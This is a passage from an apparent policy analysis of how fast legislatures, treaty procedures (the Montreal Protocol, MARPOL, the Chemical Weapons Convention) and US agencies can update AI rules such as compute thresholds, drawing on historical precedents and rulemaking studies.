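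SB 53 took almost 20 months if the count starts with its predecessor, SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September. The expert report that Newsom then commissioned gave legislators a new starting point. SB 53 also required less of developers, mainly that they publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature, which a state department advises each year. Much of the time between the two bills went into finding something that enough people, including the governor, could accept.

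The US Congress has taken longer. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. By early December 2026, more than 42 months later, Congress had not passed a comprehensive statute on frontier AI. There were three serious bills, one of them only a discussion draft, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety stalled later that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

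Congress can act quickly on AI when its members agree. In January 2025, senators reintroduced the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it that May. The EU also moved quickly on this subject, though its procedures are very different.

### Laws passed in days

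Emergencies show how little time the procedures strictly require.

On 20 September 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets from banks. Its draft was about three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House voted the resulting bill down on 29 September. After share prices plunged, the Senate passed a revised version, the House followed, and President George W. Bush signed it on 3 October, 13 days after the request. In that time, Congress added a special inspector general and an oversight panel, but its members still had little idea how the Treasury would use the money. Within two weeks of the signing, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks instead of starting with the mortgage assets it had described.

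The CARES Act, the main American pandemic relief law, was worth about $2.2 trillion. Senate Republicans introduced their text on 19 March 2020. The Senate passed a negotiated version 96 to 0 on 25 March, and President Trump signed it two days later. In April, Congress's tax analysts estimated that about 82% of the benefit of one of the law's tax breaks would go to people earning more than $1 million a year. If members had waited a few weeks, they could have had that estimate before they voted, but millions of people were losing their jobs.

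Britain's Coronavirus Act took six days to become law, from 19 to 25 March 2020, and the House of Commons approved it in one day without a formal vote. It gave the police powers over people who might be infectious. When the Crown Prosecution Service first reviewed charges under the Act, it found that all 44 were wrong because there was no evidence that the people charged might be infectious. However, Parliament had put an expiry date on most of the Act's temporary powers.

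Emergency statutes are poor models for routine AI legislation, because legislators accepted the haste only when the danger was plain and immediate. An AI disaster might produce the same urgency, but by then some of the harm could be irreversible. Emergency statutes also rely on delegation. In 2008 Congress moved fast by giving the Treasury a large sum and letting it work out the plan afterwards.

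### Procedure, knowledge and disagreement

Legislatures are slow for three reasons that often get mixed together.

*Procedure* covers the readings, committee stages, translations and votes that a bill must go through even when nobody objects to it. The time from deal to entry into force is a rough measure of this delay, because the main arguments are over by then. That stage took 236 days for the AI Act and 81 for the Omnibus. The Act was longer and needed more legal checking, but the difference suggests that officials can shorten the stage considerably when they have a deadline. In Congress, committees also compete for control of a subject. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, relays a *New York Times* report that this competition and the slow pace of legislating were holding up the AI bills.

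*Lack of knowledge* delays a law when members don't understand the technology or can't tell which remedy would work. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls Congress "unprepared" and proposes a bipartisan commission of legislators and outside experts, with an initial report due in six months. California's expert report served a similar purpose between the state's two bills. In both cases, elected members learn more and still make the decision themselves.

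*Real disagreement* remains when everyone understands the choices but wants different things. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would all create a new regulator, but they differ over whether a developer should need its approval before every release of an advanced model. Faisal attributes the stall in Congress to turf fights rather than policy, which is hard to reconcile with this evidence. Committees have turf to defend on every subject, and Congress still passed the Take It Down Act.

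Delegation works best against delays caused by legislative procedure. Once a statute lets an agency change a threshold, the agency must still follow its own procedures, but it doesn't need a majority in two chambers or a place on a crowded legislative agenda. Delegation can also help when legislators lack knowledge, because an agency can hire specialists who follow the technology all year, while a legislator may spend only a few weeks on AI between other duties.

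Delegation helps much less when legislatures are slow because their members disagree. An agency gets its powers from a statute, so the members who are blocking a rule on frontier AI can also block the law that would let an agency write one. Legislators sometimes get past this by agreeing on a vague aim and leaving the details to officials. That can be a reasonable compromise if they disagree about details. But if they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a model's release at all, the dispute continues at the agency, where the losing side can lobby officials, sue them or wait for a president who will replace them.

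A power granted when legislators agree can still be useful later, when they are deadlocked. The EPA, for example, can tighten its ozone standard even if today's members of Congress could never agree to do it. Supporters of delegation can fairly count that as an advantage. But delegation reduces democratic control most when officials decide questions on which elected representatives are split.

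## Can treaties be updated without new ratification?

States can change parts of some treaties without ratifying anything new, and the change can bind every party within six to ten months of the vote. Premise 3, that legislatures and treaty parties cannot revise rules in time, is therefore too broad where treaties are concerned. But the quick procedures work on narrow technical matters where governments already share a goal, and governments do not yet share one on frontier AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on the subject, has not entered into force.

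### The ordinary route

An ordinary amendment goes through much the same stages as a new treaty. A government proposes a text, the parties negotiate it, and a conference adopts it. Each government then decides whether to ratify it, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The amendment enters into force only after a minimum number of states have ratified it, and under most treaties it then binds only those states. A government may leave an amendment unratified because it opposes the change or because its legislature has a crowded calendar.

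Even a modest treaty change can take nearly a decade. In November 1993, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, voted to enlarge its governing council from 32 seats to 40. The change could take effect only twelve months after two-thirds of the members had accepted it. It took effect in November 2002, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. The members voted to change the council again in December 2021, and i-law lists that amendment as not yet in force.

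### Adjusting the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can update some of its terms through an *adjustment*, which is faster than an ordinary amendment. An adjustment can change how much of a listed chemical each state may produce or consume, and by when. It can also correct the figure for how much a chemical damages the ozone layer. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment.

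Under the *Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment must be based on the treaty's regular scientific assessments, and the parties must receive the proposal at least six months before they meet. They try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can decide by a two-thirds vote. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 requires that vote to include a majority of the developing countries covered by the treaty's special rules and a majority of the other parties. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, and a state can avoid it only by leaving the Protocol.

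In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought forward the end of CFC production in industrialised countries from 2000 to 1996. The change became binding on all parties ten months later, on 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The parties have used the adjustment procedure repeatedly, with five rounds between 1990 and 1999.

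Some adjustments are tiny. One from 1995 replaced "0.7" with "0.6" in the entry for methyl bromide, a pesticide, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. Others changed the treaty's goal. The 1987 text only required states to halve their use of the main CFCs, but in 1990 the parties used an adjustment to require a complete phase-out. If nobody limits how far a number may move, the power to change it can include the power to ban something.

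This power does not extend to new groups of chemicals, so the parties needed an ordinary amendment to restrict hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. They adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. It required at least 20 ratifications and entered into force in January 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it. China joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022.

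The Kigali Amendment also widened the adjustment power. According to the text published by the Government of Canada, parties may now adjust the figures for how strongly the chemicals warm the climate. By ratifying the amendment, governments agreed that later votes could change those figures without another ratification.

An adjustment binds states, but it usually affects companies only after a state changes its own law. The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to speed up its domestic schedule when the treaty's parties speed up theirs. Where no such provision applies, a fast treaty procedure may have little effect. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to enforce a decision by the parties about exemptions for methyl bromide, a less formal kind of decision than an adjustment. The court was partly concerned about whether Congress could delegate lawmaking to an international body. A fast treaty procedure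 may therefore still depend on a domestic agency with the power to act on it.

### Tacit acceptance at sea

Shipping treaties used to have the same problem as the IMO's council reform, because an amendment could not take effect until enough parties, for example two-thirds, had accepted it. The IMO explains that under *tacit acceptance*, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object beforehand, so a government's silence counts as agreement.

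MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, uses this procedure for its technical rules. Two-thirds of the parties voting must adopt a change and set a deadline for objections at least ten months away. The change fails if a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object by then. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline. A party that objects can stay out even if the change takes effect, but it gains little, because other parties can apply the rule to its ships in their ports.

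In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee adopted changes to the technical code for testing how much nitrogen oxide ships' engines emit. The *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* gives 1 September 2026 as the deadline for objections and 1 March 2027 as the start date. Even these technical changes are due to take effect almost 23 months after the vote. Governments have sometimes moved a little faster under pressure. After the September 11 attacks, they adopted security rules for ships and ports in December 2002 and put them into force by tacit acceptance in July 2004.

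At the same April meeting, the committee approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework, which would make ships pay for some of their greenhouse gas emissions. This was also a change to MARPOL and would have gone through tacit acceptance. That procedure removes the wait for ratification, but silence counts as consent only after the parties have adopted a text. The session called to adopt the framework in October 2025 reached no agreement and adjourned for a year after a roll-call vote, according to *MEPC 84 meeting summary* (2026), published by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. The United States had threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the charge.

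### Adding Novichok to the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into lists called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Any party can propose a change to these lists. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council then recommends whether to adopt it. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within 90 days, the change passes. If any party objects, the decision goes to the conference of all the parties, which looks for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote. No party can opt out of a change adopted by either route.

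On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England. ChemistryViews recounts that the British government identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-era nerve agents, and blamed Russia. At the time, the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals did not include it.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents. Russia objected at first but relented after making its own proposal, and the parties adopted both proposals by consensus, according to Fox News' *Nerve agent Novichok*. A note from the treaty's secretariat, the OPCW (2019), dates the approval to 27 November 2019. The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December, and the change became binding on all of them 180 days later, on 7 June 2020.

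The change took effect 826 days, or about 27 months, after the attack. The parties spent 633 of those days reaching a decision, including what the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* calls "months of wrangling". Shortening the formal waiting period to a week would have saved less than six months. The parties had not added anything to the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997, so they also had little practice.

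The delay probably did less harm than those figures suggest. The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it was on a list, and the listing added duties to declare the agents and accept inspections. Negotiators could design an AI treaty the same way, with a general prohibition that goes out of date slowly and a separate list or threshold that governments can update.

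### Could these procedures keep a compute threshold current?

The table shows how many times too high a compute threshold would be when it took effect after each of the waiting times above, assuming it was right when the parties adopted it. It gives one figure if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and another if it falls tenfold, which is Anson Ho's best guess.

| Change | Adoption to entry into force | Error at threefold a year | Error at tenfold a year |
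|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok listing | 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| Copenhagen adjustments | 10 months | 2.5 times | 7 times |
| MARPOL engine code | 23 months | 8 times | 77 times |
| Kigali Amendment | 27 months | 11 times | 160 times |

MARPOL's procedure was only about four months faster than the Kigali Amendment. Its main advantage is that a change binds nearly all parties at once, while Kigali bound only the states that had ratified it. For AI, this could matter more than the time saved, because a developer could move a training run to a country that had not yet ratified a lower threshold.

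None of the figures includes the time governments need to negotiate, so the real errors would be larger. Still, a treaty with a procedure like the Protocol's would do far better than one that needed nine years. Its parties could also shorten the waiting periods, because a developer that has not yet started a training run can change its plans much sooner than a ship or chemical plant can change its equipment.

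A compute threshold resembles the things these treaties update quickly, since it is a single number in a defined place, but it is harder to measure. The ozone negotiators had regular scientific assessments and national figures for production and consumption, and a laboratory can test for a nerve agent. AI developers disclose so little, and estimates of efficiency gains vary so widely, that two governments could both want to keep a threshold current and still bring very different numbers to a meeting.

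Governments would also need to agree on what an AI threshold is for. The ozone parties had accepted in 1987 that certain chemicals had to be cut, so later votes were mostly about how much and how soon. The shipping charge ran into trouble because governments disagreed about whether to have one. They could be just as divided over whether an AI threshold should track dangerous abilities or the largest developers, and a faster vote would not resolve that disagreement.

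Governments also kept control of the decisions under each treaty. International staff prepared documents and circulated notices, but states voted on the ozone and shipping changes, and any state could have forced a vote on the Novichok listing. National parliaments lost their say over each change, though many had approved the procedure when they ratified the treaty. This record is good evidence that governments can update a treaty without new ratification, but much weaker evidence for giving that power to an independent expert body, which would also have to meet the legitimacy conditions for such a transfer.

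### The AI agreements on offer

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May.

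The convention can enter into force no sooner than three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states. Even if four more signatories ratified it in December 2026, it could not enter into force before April 2027.

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, and every party must then accept it, so one party that never replies can delay an amendment indefinitely. The convention has no faster procedure for technical changes, but it contains little that would need one, because it sets broad duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and leaves the details to each party.

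The EU, for instance, declared when ratifying that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act. Ten weeks later the Digital Omnibus postponed many of the Act's high-risk rules, which required no amendment to the convention. Leaving details to domestic law makes a treaty easy to keep current, but it also lets the parties' rules diverge. A common limit on frontier models would need more exact terms.

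Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" is at an earlier stage and has no treaty text yet. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would seek agreement on it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the wrong hands. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

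G20 leaders usually issue joint statements, which need no ratification and can't be enforced in court. If the compact takes that form, governments could revise it whenever they meet, but any of them could also ignore it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. The EU is also pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects it to take time.

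### A draft treaty with an emergency power

Campaigners and researchers have gone further than governments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development and took some principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, has the most detailed updating clause. It proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less compute than several existing models used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

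They had reason to avoid the ordinary amendment process because, as they point out, states have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. Their draft creates a technical body that can change the thresholds, under an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China. When inaction would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General could change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either country could block approval.

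The draft is less clear about non-urgent changes. Under one article the Director-General proposes them, while others let the technical body make them. Either way, each Council member has a veto. The Council also appoints and can dismiss the Director-General. To inform its decisions, the technical body could test models trained within the limits to see what a given amount of compute can now achieve.

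In theory, this is fast enough for frontier AI. By Ho's best guess, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 17% in 30 days, so a threshold changed at once and confirmed within a month would stay close to its target. None of the precedents above is nearly as fast. Unlike the ozone, shipping and chemical weapons procedures, the draft also gives an unelected official real power over a threshold, though only for a month at a time.

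After that month, the two governments have to agree. This consensus rule would protect against pressure to relax the thresholds, as Scher and colleagues say, but it also lets either government block a stricter one. If the Director-General lowered the limit after a breakthrough in training and China or the United States vetoed the change, the old limit would return on day 31, even though the breakthrough had made it too loose. A clause keeping emergency restrictions in force until both countries voted to lift them would avoid this, but neither may be willing to give up that much control.

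Every other party would have even less say. The Council could amend the treaty itself by consensus, without ratification, and the remaining states could only make recommendations. A state that objected could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. If it then tried to develop superintelligence, the treaty would permit sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Montreal Protocol's parties accept majority decisions partly because each party has a vote and a majority of developing countries must also agree, but most states would have neither protection under this treaty. Scher and colleagues expect other states to join because of pressure from the two powers and benefits such as access to AI infrastructure. They acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

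Besides allowing quick updates, the draft would ban research that makes AI training more efficient, to slow the progress that makes compute thresholds outdated. If the ban worked, the technical body would rarely need its emergency power. But if research continued in secret, the thresholds could become too high before anyone on the Council knew they needed to change.

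## How long do agencies take to write and change rules?

US federal agencies usually take two to four years to write a major rule, and some take much longer. They can act within weeks when an emergency or a statute lets them skip the usual steps. Premise 4, that agencies can revise rules in time, is therefore weak for ordinary rulemaking. It is stronger when Congress has given an agency both a faster procedure and clear authority over the rule.

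### From draft to binding rule

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the basic procedure, which lawyers call *notice and comment*. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and answers the significant ones when it adopts the final version. Later statutes and presidential orders added more steps, especially for *major* rules, mostly those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. A rule about which AI developers need a licence could easily reach that threshold.

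Drafting the proposal is often the longest step and the hardest to measure. Officials collect evidence, compare options, estimate costs and benefits, and write both the rule and a justification for it. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules. For most of them, drafting took at least as long as everything between the proposal and the final rule. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) blames the courts for much of the time spent drafting. Judges may reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow, or one that rests on studies the agency had not disclosed, so officials try to have the rule almost finished before they propose it.

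The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks significant rules against the president's priorities and consults other agencies. OIRA generally has 90 days to complete its review. In 2009 its reviews typically lasted about 60 days but could take 120 or more, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*. Of the 12 rules in GAO's sample that went through this review, 10 were changed during it.

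Next, the agency publishes the proposal and usually accepts comments for one or two months. Answering the comments, revising the rule and sending it back to OIRA takes much longer. In GAO's sample, the time from proposal to final rule ranged from about half a year to nearly five years.

A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is major. Congress can reject it by passing a joint resolution. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) spent more than eight years developing a rule on workplace injuries such as back strain, and Congress rejected it this way in 2001.

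Companies or campaigners who object to the rule can sue. This often adds a year or more of uncertainty, although the rule usually stays in force unless a court suspends it. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes an emissions rule that opponents challenged in July 2025. The court did not hear oral argument until May 2026. An agency that loses may have to start again. After two defeats in court over benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent standard.

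### How long the whole process takes

The 16 rules GAO studied took just over four years on average, from the agency's own start date to the final rule. GAO chose them at random from significant rules that four agencies completed between January 2006 and May 2008. The average was just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the EPA and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. A sample of four rules from each of four agencies can't represent the whole government, but it shows how much the choice of agency could matter. The size and complexity of a rule explained little of the variation.

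As an independent commission, the SEC did not have to send its rules to OIRA. A new AI commission would probably lack that advantage, because in February 2025 President Trump ordered independent commissions to submit their significant rules as well.

OSHA has been far slower. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, including 39 months after the proposal. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. Courts require OSHA to show, industry by industry, that employers can carry out a standard and afford it. Its staff therefore have to visit workplaces, usually with the employer's permission, and just getting approval for an industry survey takes at least a year.

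OSHA's quickest standard is an awkward precedent for AI thresholds. In January 1989 the agency updated its exposure limits for several hundred chemicals at once. Many of the old limits dated from around 1970. OSHA moved quickly by spending less time on each chemical, and in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out the whole update because the agency had not shown for each one that the old limit left a significant risk and that the new limit was feasible.

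These figures cast doubt even on the weak reading of premise 4, which requires only that agencies be faster than legislatures. The EU amended its AI Act in eight months and California passed SB 53 in under nine, while many US agencies need longer than that just to turn a proposal into a final rule. Agencies compare better with Congress, which has not yet passed a comprehensive statute on frontier AI. The comparison with the EU and California is also a little unfair to agencies, because it includes only laws that legislators managed to agree on.

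Ordinary rulemaking clearly fails on the strong reading, which requires agencies to keep up with the technology. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and a threshold takes two and a half years to revise, the old threshold will be about 16 times too high by the time the new one replaces it. If the compute falls by a factor of ten each year, the old threshold will be more than 300 times too high. An agency could base the new threshold on where it expects the technology to be when the rule takes effect, but it would have to defend that forecast in court.

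A four-year rulemaking also spans a presidential election. GAO noted in 2009 that whenever the White House had changed parties since 1981, the new administration had asked agencies to delay the previous administration's last rules so it could reconsider them.

### Has rulemaking ossified?

Thomas McGarity, a law professor, gave the best-known account of ossification in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). He argued that judges, presidents and Congress had each added demands since the mid-1970s until rulemaking became slow and rigid. The APA requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but courts came to expect detailed answers to every serious objection, which can take hundreds of pages for a major rule. Agencies therefore finish fewer important rules, and avoid the process where they can by issuing informal guidance or pursuing companies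 one at a time.

Political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) and found little support for it. Using data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, they found that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly. Procedural constraints even seemed to speed rules up, though the effect might fade or reverse as a proposal got older.

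In their second study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) compared Department of the Interior rules from before and after 1976, roughly when ossification is supposed to have set in. The department issued 2,718 rules through notice and comment between 1950 and 1990. It completed most of them within a year of the proposal and the vast majority within two, and it was only a little slower after 1976. They called the evidence for ossification "mixed and relatively weak".

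Pierce, who has long argued that ossification is real, praised the Yackees' data but rejected their conclusion. He wrote that most of the thousands of rules agencies issue each year are uncontroversial and move through notice and comment quickly, while ossification affects the hundred or so with high economic stakes. He also objected that the Yackees left out the time agencies spend on a rule before proposing it. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues had found that, for 90 rules on toxic air pollutants, the EPA took about four years to reach a proposal and another year and a half to finish.

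Much of the disagreement arises because studies cover different rules and count from different starting dates. The table also includes a study by the consumer group Public Citizen, as summarised in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016).

| Study | Rules counted | When the clock starts | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee, 2012 | 2,718 Interior Department rules | Proposal | Under a year for most |
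| Public Citizen, 2016 | Economically significant rules | First listing on the government's agenda | About 2.5 years on average |
| GAO, 2009 | 16 significant rules at four agencies | Agency's own start date | About 4 years on average |
| Wagner and colleagues, 2011 | 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants | Start of work on the rule | About 5.5 years on average |
| GAO, 2012 | 58 significant OSHA standards | First public sign of work | 7 years 9 months on average |

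Pierce went too far when he applied the EPA's ratio to the Interior Department's rules and suggested that most of them actually took six to eight years. The EPA was writing contested rules for industrial polluters, and nothing suggests that routine Interior rules needed years of preparation on that scale. He also admitted that nobody had studied a large, systematic sample of the most important rules.

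The time agencies take to write a rule varies so much that a government-wide average is a poor guide to any one agency. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the government-wide median at 13 months, with just over a year at the agency that runs Medicare and two and a half years at the EPA's air office. The 13-month figure includes some rules that agencies issued without first proposing them, which lowers it.

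It is also unclear which procedures cause the delay. Cary Coglianese, reviewing this research for Jotwell, cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and the length of a rulemaking. Another study of 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies found that these decisions had not significantly impeded the agencies' goals. Abolishing one step might therefore save less time than its critics expect.

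These studies cannot count rules that agencies never attempted. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how the federal car safety agency, after defeats in court, turned from writing new safety standards to ordering recalls of defective cars. The standards it gave up on don't appear in a dataset of completed rules. Averages also leave out unfinished rules. GAO could not include OSHA's silica dust standard in its 2012 study because OSHA, which had been working on it since 1997, did not finish it until 2016. The true delays are therefore probably longer than the averages suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

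Premise 4 depends less on whether rulemaking has become slower than on whether it is fast enough now. Even if the Yackees are right that the procedures of the 1970s did little harm, a year from proposal to final rule would be a long time for a compute threshold. Pierce's distinction between routine and high-stakes rules is more useful. An agency that lowers a threshold by a method Congress has already approved may face little opposition. But if the new threshold brings another company under a licensing regime, that company has good reason to fight it, and some AI developers can spend a great deal on lawyers.

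### Rules without a proposal

Agencies can skip public notice and comment on a rule when they have good cause to find those steps "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". A government manual from 1947 gives the example of an accident investigation that shows that a new air safety rule is needed immediately. Export-control rules are largely exempt from notice and comment even without good cause, as are some other categories, including rules about military and foreign affairs.

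An agency with good cause often issues an *interim final rule*, which usually takes effect immediately, and takes comments afterwards. For uncontroversial changes it may use a *direct final rule*, which takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. Agencies developed both types of rule in practice, and ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, points out that the APA mentions neither.

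Agencies often use these routes. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), they issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010, citing good cause for 77% of those major rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counts 128 major rules that agencies labelled interim or direct final, about 11% of the 1,177 major rules from January 2013 to January 2025. This share isn't comparable with the earlier 35% because it covers only rules with those labels. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued between two and ten of these major rules a year. In 2020 and 2021, they issued 55 in response to Covid-19.

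The pandemic figures show that agencies can move quickly in an obvious emergency. An AI agency could make a similar case if, for example, researchers found a way to train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the usual compute. It would be harder to make that case for a threshold that had gradually become outdated. Courts treat good cause as "essentially an emergency procedure", and an agency that has known for years that its threshold becomes less accurate every month can hardly claim to be surprised.

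If a court rejects an agency's reasons for skipping notice and comment, it may strike down the rule. According to *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Coghlan, 2025), that is less likely if the agency has since taken comments and issued a replacement. Judges may then treat the missing step as harmless or dismiss the case as moot. In July 2025, for example, the EPA used an interim final rule to postpone limits on methane and other pollution from oil and gas sites. Environmental groups sued, but the EPA issued a replacement in December, and the court dismissed their challenge to the July rule without deciding whether it had been lawful. By then the oil and gas companies had had several months of relief.

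The same shortcut would let an AI agency relax a threshold as quickly as it could tighten one. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to repeal its definition of "showerhead", which limited the flow of water from showers with several nozzles. The department did so within a week, without seeking public comment, and gave no reason beyond the president's order. Nobody sued, perhaps because nearly all showerheads already met the old standard. Hart-Curran and Kranz note that courts have refused to accept a president's order as sufficient reason in other cases, including one about a halt to wind energy permits. A looser definition of "frontier model" could still benefit some companies until a court ruled against it.

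Some of the alarm about skipped comment periods may be overstated. In *Access Denied*, Minovi (2025) counted 182 rules issued without notice and comment among roughly 600 at six science agencies in the first six months of Trump's second term. That share, about 30%, is no higher than GAO's government-wide figures for 2003 to 2010, although these six agencies may have skipped comment less often in the past. Hart-Curran and Kranz are more concerned about the reasons for skipping comment. The White House has told agencies that they may repeal rules without comment if they themselves conclude that recent Supreme Court decisions make those rules unlawful. Few agencies had done so by mid-2026.

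Agencies also often leave interim rules in place without finalising them. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a 2020 study which found that agencies never finalised about 60% of the interim final rules they had issued since the early 1990s. In 2012 GAO reported that agencies had asked for comments on 77 major rules in its sample after issuing them. They had neither replied nor issued a follow-up rule for 26 of these, including one that had drawn 4,627 comments. When agencies did respond, GAO found, they often improved their rules. Failing to respond to comments on a compute threshold would be a practical loss as well as a democratic one, since developers know things about training costs that officials don't.

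Congress can avoid the dispute over good cause by writing a faster procedure into the statute. During the pandemic it told the Small Business Administration to make rules for a loan programme without the usual notice, and the agency issued 31 of the 116 major interim rules in GAO's 2026 study. Congress also lets the Department of Energy issue direct final rules for some efficiency standards when manufacturers, states and other interested groups jointly recommend them. The department adopted 11 major rules this way and reported no adverse comments. The procedure saves time because the parties settle their differences beforehand, which AI developers and safety campaigners might find difficult.

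### Do deadlines work?

Deadlines speed agencies up, but agencies often miss them. Congress or the courts had set timetables for 9 of OSHA's 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the rest. The deadlines may not explain all of the difference, because Congress also waived procedural steps such as public comment for at least three of the nine.

Agencies missed many of the deadlines in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Two years after the law passed, they had missed more than 60% of the deadlines that had come due, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A deadline can also delay other work. Officials told GAO in 2009 that they might shelve one rule when Congress demanded another.

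The ozone standard, which the EPA must review every five years, is a closer parallel to a compute threshold. After setting the standard in 1979, the EPA completed reviews in 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015 and 2020, several of them years late. EPA officials told GAO that the duty to review standards regularly had helped them. OSHA has no such duty, and most of the standards it adopted from industry bodies in its first two years had not changed by 2012.

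The six-month deadline in Senator Kelly's plan for AI hazard levels would be hard to meet. The fastest of the 16 rules GAO studied took about six months from proposal to final rule, and more than a year in all. The deadline is realistic only if agencies can skip some of the usual steps or if much of the technical work already exists. Otherwise, the plan's default rules would take effect.

### What recent court rulings mean for "frontier model"

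If Congress told an agency to keep a definition of "frontier model" up to date but worded the instruction vaguely, recent Supreme Court decisions would make it easier for a developer to challenge the agency's work.

For forty years, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

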